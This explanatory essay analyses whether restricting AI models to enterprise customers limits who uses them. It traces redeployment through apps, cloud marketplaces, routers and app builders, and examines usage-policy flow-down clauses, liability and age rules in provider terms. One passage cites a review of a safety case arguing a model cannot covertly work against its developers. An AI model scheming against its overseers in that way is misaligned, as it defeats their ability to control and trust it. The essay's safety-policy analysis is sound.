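# Does restricting an AI model to enterprise customers limit who can use it?

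## What does an enterprise-only restriction limit?

An enterprise-only restriction lets organisations, but not members of the public, contract for access to an AI model or one of its capabilities. Some developers count this as a safety measure. An organisation has a name, an address and a bank account, whereas a member of the public may provide little more than an email address. An organisation also stands to lose something if the developer cuts it off. But many organisations buy a model to build products for their own customers, who can number in the millions.

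The provider is the company that develops a model and sells access to it. An enterprise customer is an organisation that has a contract for access, either directly with the provider or through a cloud company. The end user is the person whose request reaches the model, whether or not the provider knows they exist. Redeployment is when an enterprise customer offers the model to people outside its organisation as part of its own product or service.

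### How a business gets a model

A business usually gets access to a model in one of three ways. The first is the provider's API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's software send requests to the model. The provider issues an API key, a secret string that the software attaches to every request, and bills the customer for all requests made with that key. The customer's programmers decide what the software sends and who can trigger a request. The second is a cloud marketplace, where a cloud company offers models from several providers alongside its storage and computing power, and the business adds the model to an account it already has. The third is a ready-made chat product, for which the business buys workplace seats, one account for each member of staff.

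OpenAI's Services Agreement, published in May 2025, covers API access and workplace accounts, whether the customer buys from OpenAI or from a reseller. It gives business customers the right to build the API into their own applications and make those applications available to end users. The agreement defines an end user as anyone who reaches the service under the customer's account or uses the customer's application, with examples including employees, consultants, customers and students. The term therefore covers both a company's staff and members of the public who download its app. The customer may not resell its account or pass its API keys to anyone, which limits how access spreads. The public can still use the app, because the company's server adds the key to each request and users never need to hold it. xAI, which develops the Grok models, grants its business customers much the same right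 to combine its API with their own products and offer the result to their end users.

OpenAI also sells to the public, under a separate contract. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) cover ChatGPT and other services for individuals, and leave the API and ChatGPT Enterprise to the business terms. The Services Agreement in force since January 2026 applies to customers who are "businesses and developers", according to the copy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents. The contract depends on the type of customer. When a shopper asks a question in a retailer's app built on the API, the business terms apply because the retailer is OpenAI's customer, even though the shopper is a consumer in the ordinary sense.

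### Safety cases and conditions of use

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries have relied on them for decades, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, takes its definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, which is the set of conditions under which the argument is valid. The paper sketches a safety case for an imaginary model, with the objective of keeping the probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. Its scope includes the condition that anyone with a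 free online account can access the model through an API.

If access to a model changes, the safety case's argument is about a different situation. Buhl and colleagues count who can access a model, and in what ways, among the key elements of its operational context. They also want the developer to state beforehand which expansions of access the safety case already covers and which would require an updated one.

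Engineers of self-driving cars define conditions of use more exactly, with an operational design domain, the stated set of conditions for which a system's makers have designed it and argued its safety. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the definition from automated driving, which mentions restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) applies the same notion to safety-critical AI systems more widely. Safety in one set of conditions does not guarantee safety in another. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets, or on the same motorway in snow.

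### Why limit the users?

A general-purpose language model has no operational design domain, meaning a defined set of conditions in which it is intended to operate. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that this makes the model's risk intractable to evaluate, because there are too many applications and each brings its own risks. She compares aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than a "generic" vehicle for every domain. She proposes defining the domain and carrying out a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Her sample list has seventeen fields of application, from finance and law to human health and defence, each with many uses. If customers can build almost anything on an API, its provider would have to complete a very large number of assessments before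 the first sale.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) attributes the problem to older safety case practice, which relies on well-specified system boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes. Generative AI has none of these. Buhl and colleagues call it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually, and suggest that developers may have to narrow the scope of a safety case, for instance to one specific application rather than general release.

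A provider may also be able to narrow the scope by specifying who will use its model, even if it cannot say what they will do with it. Khlaaf's list of what a domain should specify includes users as well as applications, with "end user" and "model user" as separate entries. If the users are few, known and professionally employed, the provider can argue that dangerous uses are unlikely, even though the model could support them.

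The idea of controlling access in this way goes back to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which proposed that developers offer controlled interaction with a model, preferably one kept on their own servers, instead of handing out copies. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Further controls stop users from getting round these by modifying or reproducing the model. Some use controls are built into the software, and others are procedural. In Shevlane's example, a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients could strip medical text from the training data, or vet applicants and turn away those who want the model for diagnosis. An enterprise-only restriction is a coarse procedural use control, because it tests only whether the applicant is an organisation.

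The DeepMind paper divides the vetting of applicants into two policies. A use-case policy sets out what people may do with a dual-use capability, one that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. To apply it, the developer might ask users to state their intended use, and would then have to keep monitoring whether their queries match the statement. A user policy covers who the applicants are and whether they can be trusted. For this, the paper borrows banking's know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a company verifies who a customer is. The developer could ask for government-issued identification, consult lists of known terrorists and review the applicant's past queries.

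A provider can do much of the identity check once, when a customer signs up, but it has to monitor use continually. This is an understandable reason to rely on limits on users. Those limits work best when the party that passes the check is also the party that uses the model. The DeepMind paper proposes that developers penalise evasions such as letting unauthorised individuals use a registered account. A customer that redeploys the model isn't evading the check, because it is allowed to give access to people who never went through it.

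### Three rules under one name

How far a limit on users helps therefore depends on which users it reaches, and "enterprise-only" can describe at least three different rules.

The loosest enterprise-only restriction is a signature-only rule, under which only organisations may contract for the model but may then serve anyone with it. They may even offer pass-through access, where end users can send the model more or less any request. A bounded-product rule is stricter and allows organisations to redeploy the model to the public only as a fixed function, such as a button that translates a message or summarises a bill. An internal-use-only rule is the strictest and allows the customer to give access only to its own staff.

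A hypothetical bank has 500 analysts and a public app with 5 million users. For simplicity, we assume that no analyst has the app. The bank wants the model for both groups and signs one contract.

Under the signature-only rule, the bank can put a general chat assistant in the app, and 5,000,500 people can then ask the model their own questions. Under the bounded-product rule, the app might use the model to label each payment as rent, groceries or travel. The customer taps a button and the bank's software writes the request. The same 5,000,500 people are end users, but the 5 million customers can't ask about pathogens or software vulnerabilities while the function stays fixed. If the bank adds a free-text box, this limit weakens because people can type things the bank did not plan for. Under the internal-use-only rule, the end users are the 500 analysts, and the app has to run on another model.

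| Rule | Contracts | People who can send open-ended requests | People who get only a fixed function | All end users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature-only, with a chat assistant in the app | 1 | 5,000,500 | 0 | 5,000,500 |
| Bounded product | 1 | 500 | 5,000,000 | 5,000,500 |
| Internal use only | 1 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100,000 would try to use the model to cause serious harm if they could send it any request. The expected number of such people is 0.005 among 500 analysts and about 50 among 5,000,500 people with pass-through access. The real gap is probably wider, since the bank interviewed its analysts and can dismiss them. For the bounded product, the number is somewhere between the two, depending on how well the bound holds.

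The contract column has the same entry in every row. An enterprise-only restriction limits who can sign the contract, but it limits who can send requests only if another rule restricts how customers redeploy the model.

An enterprise contract does establish who is responsible for the requests. In its terms for US government buyers, OpenAI (2026) holds the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including what end users do through the customer's application. This gives customers a reason to police their apps, and some will do it well. But making the customer responsible does not change how many people can reach the model, so the effect on safety comes from the policing, which a provider would need to demonstrate separately.

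More than one company can also separate the provider from the person using the model. In January 2026, OpenAI signed a three-year agreement with ServiceNow, a maker of business software, to build its models into ServiceNow's products. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI and ServiceNow partner to embed AI agents across business software* (2026), the deal depends on ServiceNow's customers using the models in those products. If those customers build products on the model for their own users, ServiceNow becomes an intermediary platform, a customer that adds a further layer between provider and end user. The end user can then be anyone, even if every contract in the chain is between enterprises.

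The end users can also change over the life of a contract. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which assesses an argument that a model is incapable of covertly working against its developers, asks for explicit conditions under which a safety case ceases to hold, including conditions about the deployment context. It warns that even a well-built safety case "degrades silently" as the system and its environment change, unless there is a mechanism for keeping it valid. The invented bank could cause this without breaking any rule. Suppose it signs under the signature-only rule and at first gives the model only to its analysts, and the provider writes a safety case around 500 professionals. A year later the bank adds the chat assistant to its app. Nobody signs anything new and the provider has no more customers than before, but the number of end users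 has grown ten-thousandfold.

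## How does one enterprise contract come to serve the public?

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* for businesses using its Claude models are "not for consumer use", but they let a business use Claude in products for its own customers and end users. As with OpenAI's business terms, this limit applies to the party that signs the contract.

### The routes

In the simplest case, a company builds an app on the API and offers it to the public. The company signs the contract with the provider, runs its own login and pays for the requests its users trigger. Each request passes through the company's server on its way to the provider, so both can see the text. The company can close one person's account. The provider can cut off all of the company's users at once by suspending the company, but it can single out one person only if the company attaches a user identifier to each request.

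Lovable, a Swedish company, sells an app of this kind. A user describes a piece of software in ordinary language, and Lovable uses models from Anthropic and other providers to write it. The user has an account with Lovable and doesn't need one with Anthropic.

A company can also put a model into a product that many people already use. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year deal in a joint statement (Google, 2026). Google's Gemini will be the basis for the next generation of Apple's models, which power features such as the voice assistant Siri. Apple's AI features will continue to run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system. If that covers every request, Google may never receive what people ask Siri, so it could end the deal but would have no obvious way to refuse an individual question.

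A new app also gains users more slowly than a deal with Apple does, because it has to find them one at a time, whereas Apple's customers had bought their phones before the deal.

On a cloud marketplace, it is harder to tell who has a contract with whom. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from several companies through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller of Claude, so a business that uses Claude there accepts Anthropic's terms, including the permission to serve its own end users. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock, so a business that uses both Claude and Qwen there has contracts with two sellers.

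Alba, Torrence and Day (2026) report in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* that the three cloud companies' share of Anthropic's revenue rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. The 48% figure comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock market flotation. The cloud companies bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. A marketplace adds a company between the provider and whatever a business builds on the model, but the business still has to build something before the public can use the model this way.

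Routers and app builders are intermediary platforms, whose customers build products for customers of their own. A router accepts requests in one standard format and forwards each to the model the customer chose. OpenRouter is one such router. Its *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) lets a business make the service available to its own "End Customers". The business must also accept the terms of each model it uses, and either OpenRouter or the model's provider can suspend the business's access if it breaks those terms.

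An app builder extends access further, because its customers don't need to know how to program. Apps made with Lovable can call AI models themselves, separately from the models that wrote the apps. According to Lovable's documentation, when a user asks for a feature such as a chat assistant, Lovable writes the code that calls the model, creates an API key for the project and charges the user for the requests. The available models include Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both released in September 2026. If someone copies a project, Lovable gives the copy a new key. Even free accounts get a small monthly allowance for AI requests from published apps.

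A hobbyist can therefore publish a chatbot for strangers without dealing with a model provider. The hobbyist could not have signed an enterprise-only contract, but doesn't have to, because Lovable has the contract. Netlify, which hosts websites, similarly lets its customers' code call AI models without a separate account or key for each provider.

Lovable always records a summary of each AI request from these apps, including the model, the cost and the time. It can also keep the full text, a setting that is on by default for free and Pro plans and off by default for Business and Enterprise plans. When the setting is on, Lovable and the app's owner can read the request and the answer for up to 90 days, although free accounts can look back only one day.

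Some people also resell access in breach of terms such as Anthropic's, which allow resale only with the company's express approval.

The table compares the licensed routes. In the last two rows, the business or person that runs the app may have no direct relationship with the provider beyond accepting its terms.

| Route | Who holds the contract with the provider | Who logs the end user in | Who sees the request | Who can cut access |
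|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app on the API | The app company | The app company | The app company and the provider | The app company, for one person; the provider, for the whole company |
| Model inside an existing product | The product's maker | The product's maker | The maker; also the provider, if the model runs on its servers | The maker; the provider, under the contract |
| Cloud marketplace | The business, if the provider is the seller; otherwise the cloud company | The business | The business and the cloud company; the provider's view depends on the service | The business, the cloud company and the provider |
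| Router | The router; its customers also accept the model's terms | The router's customer, or a customer of that customer | Every company that forwards it, and the provider | Every company in the chain, for those below it |
| App builder | The app builder | The app's owner, if the app has a login at all | The app builder and the provider; the owner, if the builder keeps the text | The app's owner, the app builder and the provider |

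The provider does not appear in the login column of any row. It may receive the request and be able to stop the service, but another company decides whether to ask the end user for a name.

### One request through four companies

Suppose a garden centre rents a chat assistant for its website from a small software firm. The firm reaches Claude through OpenRouter, which we assume sends requests directly to Anthropic rather than through a cloud company. Both businesses are invented, but the handling of identities follows OpenRouter's documentation.

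A shopper signs in to a garden centre's website and asks which garden chemicals are dangerous to mix. Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident, but a few might want to cause harm. The garden centre is well placed to judge her intent because it has her name, delivery address and past orders, and can see that she was reading a weedkiller's safety page when she opened the chat.

The garden centre's server sends the question and a customer number to the software firm. The firm doesn't need her name, address or order history to answer, so the garden centre leaves them out.

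The firm adds its own instructions to the question, such as to be polite and to recommend products in stock, and sends everything to OpenRouter with the firm's API key. The request comes from the firm's server, so it doesn't include the network address of the shopper's phone. It doesn't include the name of the garden centre either, unless the firm put it in the instructions. The firm may fill in an optional field with a code it chooses for the shopper.

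OpenRouter then replaces the firm's key with its own credentials and forwards the request to Anthropic. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, where a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter includes the code in a hash, a scrambled string from which the recipient can't practically recover the original. It never forwards the code itself. Anthropic receives the question, the firm's instructions and the hash, and can't tell from these that the user is a shopper.

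Anthropic receives the full text of the question and can run whatever filters it likes on it, but the information that would help it judge an ambiguous question or connect the question with others has been lost along the way. If the same shopper asks a related question the next day through a different company's app, that question will probably arrive with a different identifying string, and Anthropic will have no easy way to tell that both came from her.

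The firm might also leave the optional field empty. The provider then identifies all of the firm's end users as a single user. OpenRouter warns that a block triggered by one of them can affect the firm's whole account, so one shopper's misbehaviour could disable the assistant for every shop that rents it.

Tracing a request back is slow for a related reason. OpenRouter does not log the text of its enterprise customers' requests unless they opt in. If Anthropic reported a worrying question, OpenRouter could probably identify the firm's account, but the firm would have to work out which shop sent it, and the shop would have to find the shopper. Each step works only if the company kept the right record and is willing to look it up.

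Real chains can be just as long. Opper's *How to add secure, GDPR-compliant AI to your Lovable app* describes an app made with Lovable that sends its requests through a backend function and then Opper's gateway to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. This chain involves four parties: the provider, Opper, Lovable and the app's owner. Opper presents the gateway as an advantage because the owner can use it to filter out personal information before requests reach the model. This filtering protects the end user's privacy, but it also removes information the provider could have used to recognise them.

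In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, recalls that Anthropic received an order in the summer of 2026 to block foreign nationals from its top models. By his account, the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone. Karstens does not blame redeployment, and Anthropic may have had the same trouble with its direct users. But a request from a shop's server doesn't normally include the shopper's nationality, so redeployment can only make such an order harder to follow.

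### Three products and the contracts behind them

Lovable's published figures show the scale of one redeployer. Anthropic's 2025 case study, *Lovable helps anyone create software 20x faster with Claude*, reports more than one million active users a month. Dataconomy's *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after 200 million funding round*, published that November, reports nearly 8 million users. The higher figure may include people who signed up and left, so the two don't necessarily conflict. A newer version of Anthropic's case study reports more than 50 million projects built on Lovable, with over 200,000 added each day.

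Those millions build software with Lovable, and the people who use that software are a second group served through the same contract. The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees* (2026) reports 720 million monthly visits to projects built on the platform, an unaudited figure from Lovable. It is a poor measure of how many people reach a model, because one person can make many visits, and a visitor to a wedding website with no AI feature never sends a request to Claude. Still, if only one visit in a hundred involved an AI feature, that would be 7.2 million visits a month by people who may not know that the feature runs on another company's model.

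Lovable also uses OpenAI's models, so its users get access to AI models through its contracts with at least two providers. Each of those providers gains only one customer, Lovable, however many people use its product.

OpenRouter is larger by some measures. In its May 2026 funding announcement, it reported more than 8 million developers and over 400 models (OpenRouter, 2026). It was processing 25 trillion tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) a week, up from 5 trillion six months earlier. The developers are spread across many providers' models, so no single provider's contract with OpenRouter can account for all 8 million. But the figure also leaves out the people who use what those developers build.

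The deal between Apple and Google could exceed both. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports that Apple has more than two billion active devices and that Google's technology already powers much of Galaxy AI, the AI features on Samsung's phones. Gemini would have fewer users than Apple has devices, since many people own several and some older models may not run the new features. Two billion is an upper limit on how many people the agreement might reach, and it is about 250 times Lovable's 8 million.

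### Counting customers and counting users

A provider knows how many customers it has, but to count end users, it has to add up the people each customer serves. The sum is an upper limit, because one person may use several of the products and be counted more than once. If most customers serve hundreds of people and a few serve millions, those few make up most of the sum.

The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the 12 months to the end of September 2026. As an illustration, if exactly 11,900 customers each gave Claude to 500 members of staff and none served the public, they would have 5.95 million end users in total.

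If one of these customers launches a public app the size of Lovable, with 8 million users, the total number of end users rises to 13.95 million, and that customer accounts for 57% of it. If the provider then signs another 1,000 customers with 500 staff each, its customer count grows by 8% and its end users by less than 4%. One more customer with a public app used by 100 million people would multiply the total by about eight.

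After the first app launches, the mean of about 1,170 end users per customer isn't much help, because it describes none of the 11,900 customers. A survey could easily mislead too. If the provider asked 100 random customers how many people they serve, it would have a more than 99% chance of missing the one with the app, and would then estimate a total of 5.95 million end users, less than half the true number. It would do better to find its largest redeployers first and count their users directly.

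A list of Anthropic's biggest customers by revenue could leave out some of the biggest redeployers. Payment depends on how much text the models process and at what price, which can have little to do with the number of people involved. A thousand engineers who run coding agents all day may cost their employer more than a shopping app pays for a million people who each ask one short question a month. ITPro reports that Anthropic's two biggest customers each accounted for 12% of revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, the top five brought in about a quarter, and none exceeded 10%. The filing does not name the 2025 customers, so they may or may not serve the public.

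The Tribune's figures sort Anthropic's customers only by revenue, with about 250 at $10 million or more, so they don't show what share of customers offer Claude to the public. Even an exact share would not be enough to determine the number of end users, because in the example above, one redeployer among 11,900 customers more than doubled that number.

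## What must a customer pass on to its users?

A provider can extend its rules to people it has no contract with by using a flow-down clause, a contract term that requires a customer to impose the provider's use restrictions on its own users.

Suppose a provider's usage policy forbids people to write phishing emails (fraudulent messages that trick the recipient into revealing a password) with its model. The customer accepts this policy when it signs the contract. The flow-down clause requires the customer to put the same rule in the terms of its app, which users accept when they open an account. A user who writes phishing emails anyway has broken a promise to the customer, but made none to the provider. The customer may have broken its own promise to the provider.

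People who use a provider's own chatbot have a contract directly with the provider. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract between Anthropic and the individual, who agrees to them by using the service. ChatGPT users likewise promise OpenAI not to bypass its safety measures. Someone who uses the same model through a retailer's app makes that promise to the retailer, if they make it at all. Under xAI's business terms, a customer's right to serve end users creates no direct contract between xAI and those users, and the customer remains responsible to xAI for each of them.

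### What the terms require

Anthropic and OpenAI both hold customers responsible for their users, but neither specifies the exact wording of a customer's own terms. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, "Customer and its Users may only use the Services in compliance with these Terms". The terms incorporate Anthropic's usage policy and its list of supported countries. A customer could copy the usage policy into its own terms, link to it, or leave it out and rely on filters.

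The customer must warn its users that factual claims in the model's answers may be false and need checking. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also require a customer that buys workplace seats to tell the people who use them that Anthropic's usage policy applies. The commercial terms don't require this second notice for people who use an app built on the API, although those people are much less likely than an employee to know whose model they are using.

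OpenAI words this differently. Under the May 2025 version of its agreement, the customer "will not, and will not permit End Users to" break the law or OpenAI's policies, bypass safety measures or trade API keys, among other things. OpenAI's terms for US government buyers use the same wording.

The table compares these terms with Anthropic (2024), an older contract for businesses that used Claude through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models.

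| Question | Anthropic on Vertex, March 2024 | Anthropic, current commercial terms | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the customer serve the public? | Implied, since the terms mention the customer's own customers and end users | Yes | Yes |
| Must it bind its users to the usage policy? | No set method | No set method; a notice for workplace seats | No set method |
| Must it achieve compliance, or only try? | "Reasonable efforts" | Users may use the service only in compliance | It must not "permit" violations |
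| May it resell? | The use restrictions do not mention resale | Only with Anthropic's express approval | It may not resell or lease access to its account |
| What information must it give? | Answers to reasonable requests, including about its identity and use | The same | Accurate account details, and notice of unauthorised access |

A business that gets Claude through Amazon Bedrock has the same duties as one that buys it directly from Anthropic. AWS reproduces the August 2025 terms for Claude on Bedrock, and they match Anthropic's current terms on all five points.

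Anthropic's information clause covers the customer's identity and its use of the service. It might also cover questions about end users, because it allows any reasonable request that supports compliance with the usage policy. But a customer can only hand over the records it has, and the clause doesn't require it to keep any. If the garden centre from the earlier example lets shoppers use its assistant without signing in, it may only have a network address and the time of the chat to give Anthropic.

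Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, rewritten in autumn 2026, applies to anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including "the end users of products or services integrating Claude". The new version is dated 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas and to Anthropic as quoted in Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026).

A shopper who asks the garden centre's assistant a question therefore falls under the policy, though she may not know it exists. The policy requires consumer-facing chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but the notice doesn't have to name Anthropic or Claude. If she has never heard of Anthropic, it is hard to see how she could have agreed to its rules. The policy can still affect her, because Anthropic uses it to decide when to warn, slow down or cut off an account, including the one that serves her.

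### Resale and redeployment

The new policy also forbids people to "resell, proxy, or otherwise provide access to Claude through unauthorized means". Its examples are services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or that misrepresent "the product or client being used".

"Client" in this rule probably means the software that sends the requests, such as an unofficial program that pretends to be Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The policy doesn't mention end users at that point. The Russian technology site iXBT interprets the rule differently in *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* ("Anthropic has banned reselling and proxying access to Claude", 2026). According to iXBT, the rule bans businesses from misrepresenting their end users when they build Claude into other services. If that were correct, a false account of who uses a product would itself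 be a breach.

It isn't always clear where a product ends and resale begins. A company that sells other people its API key is clearly reselling access, while a tax program that uses Claude to sort receipts is clearly a product. A bare chat window that sends every message to Claude unchanged and charges a monthly fee is somewhere in between, and neither Anthropic's commercial terms nor its usage policy specifies how much a customer has to add. This kind of pass-through access is the form of redeployment that most resembles resale, and it lets end users do the most with the model.

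Approved resale can give a provider more control over the buyer than redeployment gives it over the people served. Carahsoft, which sells software to public bodies, publishes terms for buyers who get Claude through a reseller. These buyers still accept Anthropic's own terms, including the usage policy. So Anthropic restricts resale, which in this case gives it a contract with the buyer, and freely permits redeployment, which usually gives it no contract with the people served. This makes commercial sense, since an unapproved reseller competes with Anthropic for customers and an app brings in new revenue, but it is backwards as a way of controlling who uses the model.

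### Trying and succeeding

In March 2024, a business that used Claude through Vertex had to comply with Anthropic's usage policy and use "reasonable efforts" to ensure that its users did too. Anthropic's earlier direct terms and Bedrock terms had the same wording. The current terms have dropped the phrase.

The old wording created a duty of effort, which a customer meets by taking sensible steps, even if a determined user gets around them. Under a duty of result, the customer is in breach whenever a user breaks the rule, however careful the customer was.

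Suppose an app has a million users. Its owner includes the usage policy in its terms, filters requests and closes the accounts of users who break the policy, but 20 people still use the app to write malicious software. The owner has probably done enough if its contract only requires it to try to prevent misuse (a duty of effort), but it has broken the contract 20 times if it must actually prevent misuse (a duty of result).

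Anthropic's current terms restrict what users may do with the service and come close to requiring the customer to ensure that users comply. Anthropic also makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, so a customer would struggle to deny responsibility for a user's violation. OpenAI's wording is slightly more lenient, because a company that had no way of knowing about a violation could claim that it didn't "permit" it. But OpenAI also makes the customer responsible for everything its end users do, which weakens that defence.

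But Anthropic's new wording mainly takes away a defence that a customer could have used in a dispute over whether it had broken the contract. The 2024 terms already let Anthropic have a customer suspended if any of its users broke the policy, and they required the customer to cover claims against Anthropic that arose from its users' violations. Neither rule made an exception for customers who had tried hard to prevent violations. Anthropic could also end the contract without a reason on 30 days' notice.

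It also doesn't improve the customer's ability to control its users, which varies a lot from rule to rule. Some rules in Anthropic's new policy concern product design. If a product uses Claude to recommend that an individual buy or sell a specific investment, a qualified person must review the recommendation before the individual receives it, and the individual must be told that AI helped produce it. The bank from the earlier example can comply by having its app refer requests for such recommendations to a human adviser or decline them. A duty of result is reasonable here because the bank controls the product.

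Other rules, such as the bans on fraud and malicious software, concern what users intend. The bank can filter requests, but it can't guarantee that none of its 5 million customers will disguise a harmful one.

A third set of rules depends on facts about the user that the customer may not have. Customers may not give end users access in breach of Anthropic's policy on supported regions. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026), Anthropic has clarified that this excludes people in unsupported regions and certain entities controlled by owners there. An app can estimate a user's country from a network address, although the user can disguise it. Somebody has to look up who owns a business user. The policy also forbids giving access to anyone Anthropic has banned, but it includes no list of banned people, so a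 customer could break this rule and have no way to find out.

These access rules come closest to requiring a customer to know its end users. But they only prohibit serving certain people, so a customer that never asks who its users are may still comply if none of them happen to be prohibited.

A duty of effort can be more useful for a safety case than a duty of result, as long as the provider specifies the effort. If the contract lists measures, such as a filter, a login and a way to close accounts, the provider can check whether they exist before anything goes wrong. Under a duty of result, the provider has nothing to check until a user breaks a rule and somebody notices. The 2024 terms lacked this advantage because they did not define reasonable efforts. A provider could impose both duties by requiring listed measures and holding the customer responsible for any violations that get past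 them.

### What a breach costs

When a customer's users break the rules, the provider can suspend the customer's access, end the contract or claim damages for breach. It can also rely on an indemnity, which is a promise by the customer to cover the provider's costs if someone else sues the provider.

Suspension is Anthropic's quickest remedy. It may suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes that one of the customer's users is breaking the policy. Ending the contract for a breach takes longer, because the customer has 30 days to fix the problem. On Vertex in 2024, Anthropic had to go through Google to suspend a customer. It also received figures on how much the customer used the model but not the text of the requests, so it could be slow to learn of a violation that it had the right to punish.

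OpenAI has a more precise remedy for workplace accounts. If an end user breaks the agreement, OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend that person's account, and can suspend it itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. This works for an employee with a ChatGPT seat, but not for a shopper using a retailer's app, who has no OpenAI account.

The provider may not recover much money from a customer. Both companies limit ordinary damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with some exceptions. A small software firm that spends $2,000 a month on Claude would owe at most $24,000 for a breach of contract, whatever harm its users caused. The indemnity has no such limit, but it applies only if someone brings a claim against the provider. Even then, a firm with $100,000 in the bank can't pay a $10 million judgment. Few customers of any size could cover the cost of the catastrophes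 that safety cases usually concern.

The threat of these remedies can make customers more careful. A company whose whole product runs on Claude has good reason to fear a suspension, and may spend far more on filters and moderation than the contract requires. OpenAI normally protects API customers against copyright and similar claims, but under its *Service Terms* a customer loses this protection if its end users disable or ignore the relevant filtering or safety features. This also gives customers a financial reason to build apps in which users can't switch those features off.

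The end user feels little of this pressure. If a customer closes someone's account, that person can open one with another app, which may run on the same model. Someone willing to commit a serious crime is also unlikely to worry about breaking an app's terms of use. The contract mainly influences companies that want to stay in business, which would rarely misuse the model on purpose anyway.

### When a second company comes between

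A flow-down clause must cover more people when a customer's own customers build products on the model. Under xAI's contract, if the order form allows a customer's end users to build the service into their own products, "End-Users" also includes the people who use those products. The first customer is therefore responsible to xAI for people two steps away from it.

Anthropic and OpenAI reach a similar result by holding the customer responsible for all activity under its account, however many companies are involved. On paper, then, the first customer remains responsible when a second intermediary is added, and probably when a third is.

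The rule itself may not reach the end user. In the garden centre example, the software firm had to accept Anthropic's rules to use Claude through OpenRouter, but the garden centre has a contract only with the firm. If the firm didn't include the usage policy in that contract, the garden centre may never have seen the policy and so may be unable to pass it on.

The rule reaches the shopper only if OpenRouter, the firm and the garden centre each pass it on. If each had an independent 80% chance of doing so, the rule would reach her about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The 80% is invented, but even if each company were fairly diligent, the rule would often fail to get through several of them.

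The indemnity also depends on each contract in the chain, and it does not stop the shopper from sending the request. If somebody sues Anthropic over what the shopper did, Anthropic can seek the money from its customer, OpenRouter. OpenRouter can recover it from the software firm only if their contract provides for it, and the same is true between the firm and the garden centre. Each company may also be unable to pay all that it owes the company above it.

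With app builders such as Lovable, the second intermediary may be a hobbyist. A company with a lawyer might read a provider's usage policy and write terms for its own users, but someone who made a chatbot in an afternoon and shared the link with strangers probably hasn't written any.

### Age limits

Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai, its own chatbot, to be 18 or over, which is a stricter age limit than it sets for the products its customers build. According to *Protecting Well-Being of Users*, a summary of Anthropic's safeguards, people confirm their age when they create an account, and Anthropic flags conversations for review if a user mentions being a minor. It is also developing classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect subtler signs of a user's age.

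An Anthropic customer, by contrast, may let minors talk directly to a product that runs on Claude. Anthropic's usage policy requires such a customer to obey the law and follow separate guidelines, in which Anthropic says that organisations serving minors should add their own safety features because they are best placed to understand how their users will behave. An earlier copy of the guidelines suggests age verification, content filtering, monitoring and educational material.

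The customer has some choice over which of these measures to adopt. The usage policy makes the guidelines compulsory, and Anthropic's *Child Safety Guidance for Developers* describes them as safeguards that Anthropic "requires". But the guidelines list the measures as ones that a customer's safeguards "may include", so a developer that filtered content but never checked anyone's age could argue that it had complied.

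A third rule applies to American primary and secondary schools. Under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, a school may make Claude available only to its own employees, and only for educational purposes. Anthropic can therefore limit a customer to internal use when it wants to.

A 15-year-old who wants help with an essay can't have an account on Claude.ai, and her school can't give her access under the K-12 terms. But a start-up that has signed the ordinary commercial terms can offer her a homework app built on Claude, as long as it follows the guidelines for minors. Anthropic has a contract with the start-up but none with her or her parents.

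There are decent reasons to treat the app differently, since a maths tutor for teenagers can refuse every topic except maths, and a company that sells to schools may know its users' ages better than Anthropic could. But the terms don't limit products for minors to narrow functions. They would also allow a general chat assistant for teenagers, with roughly the same abilities as the chatbot that excludes them, if its maker added suitable safeguards.

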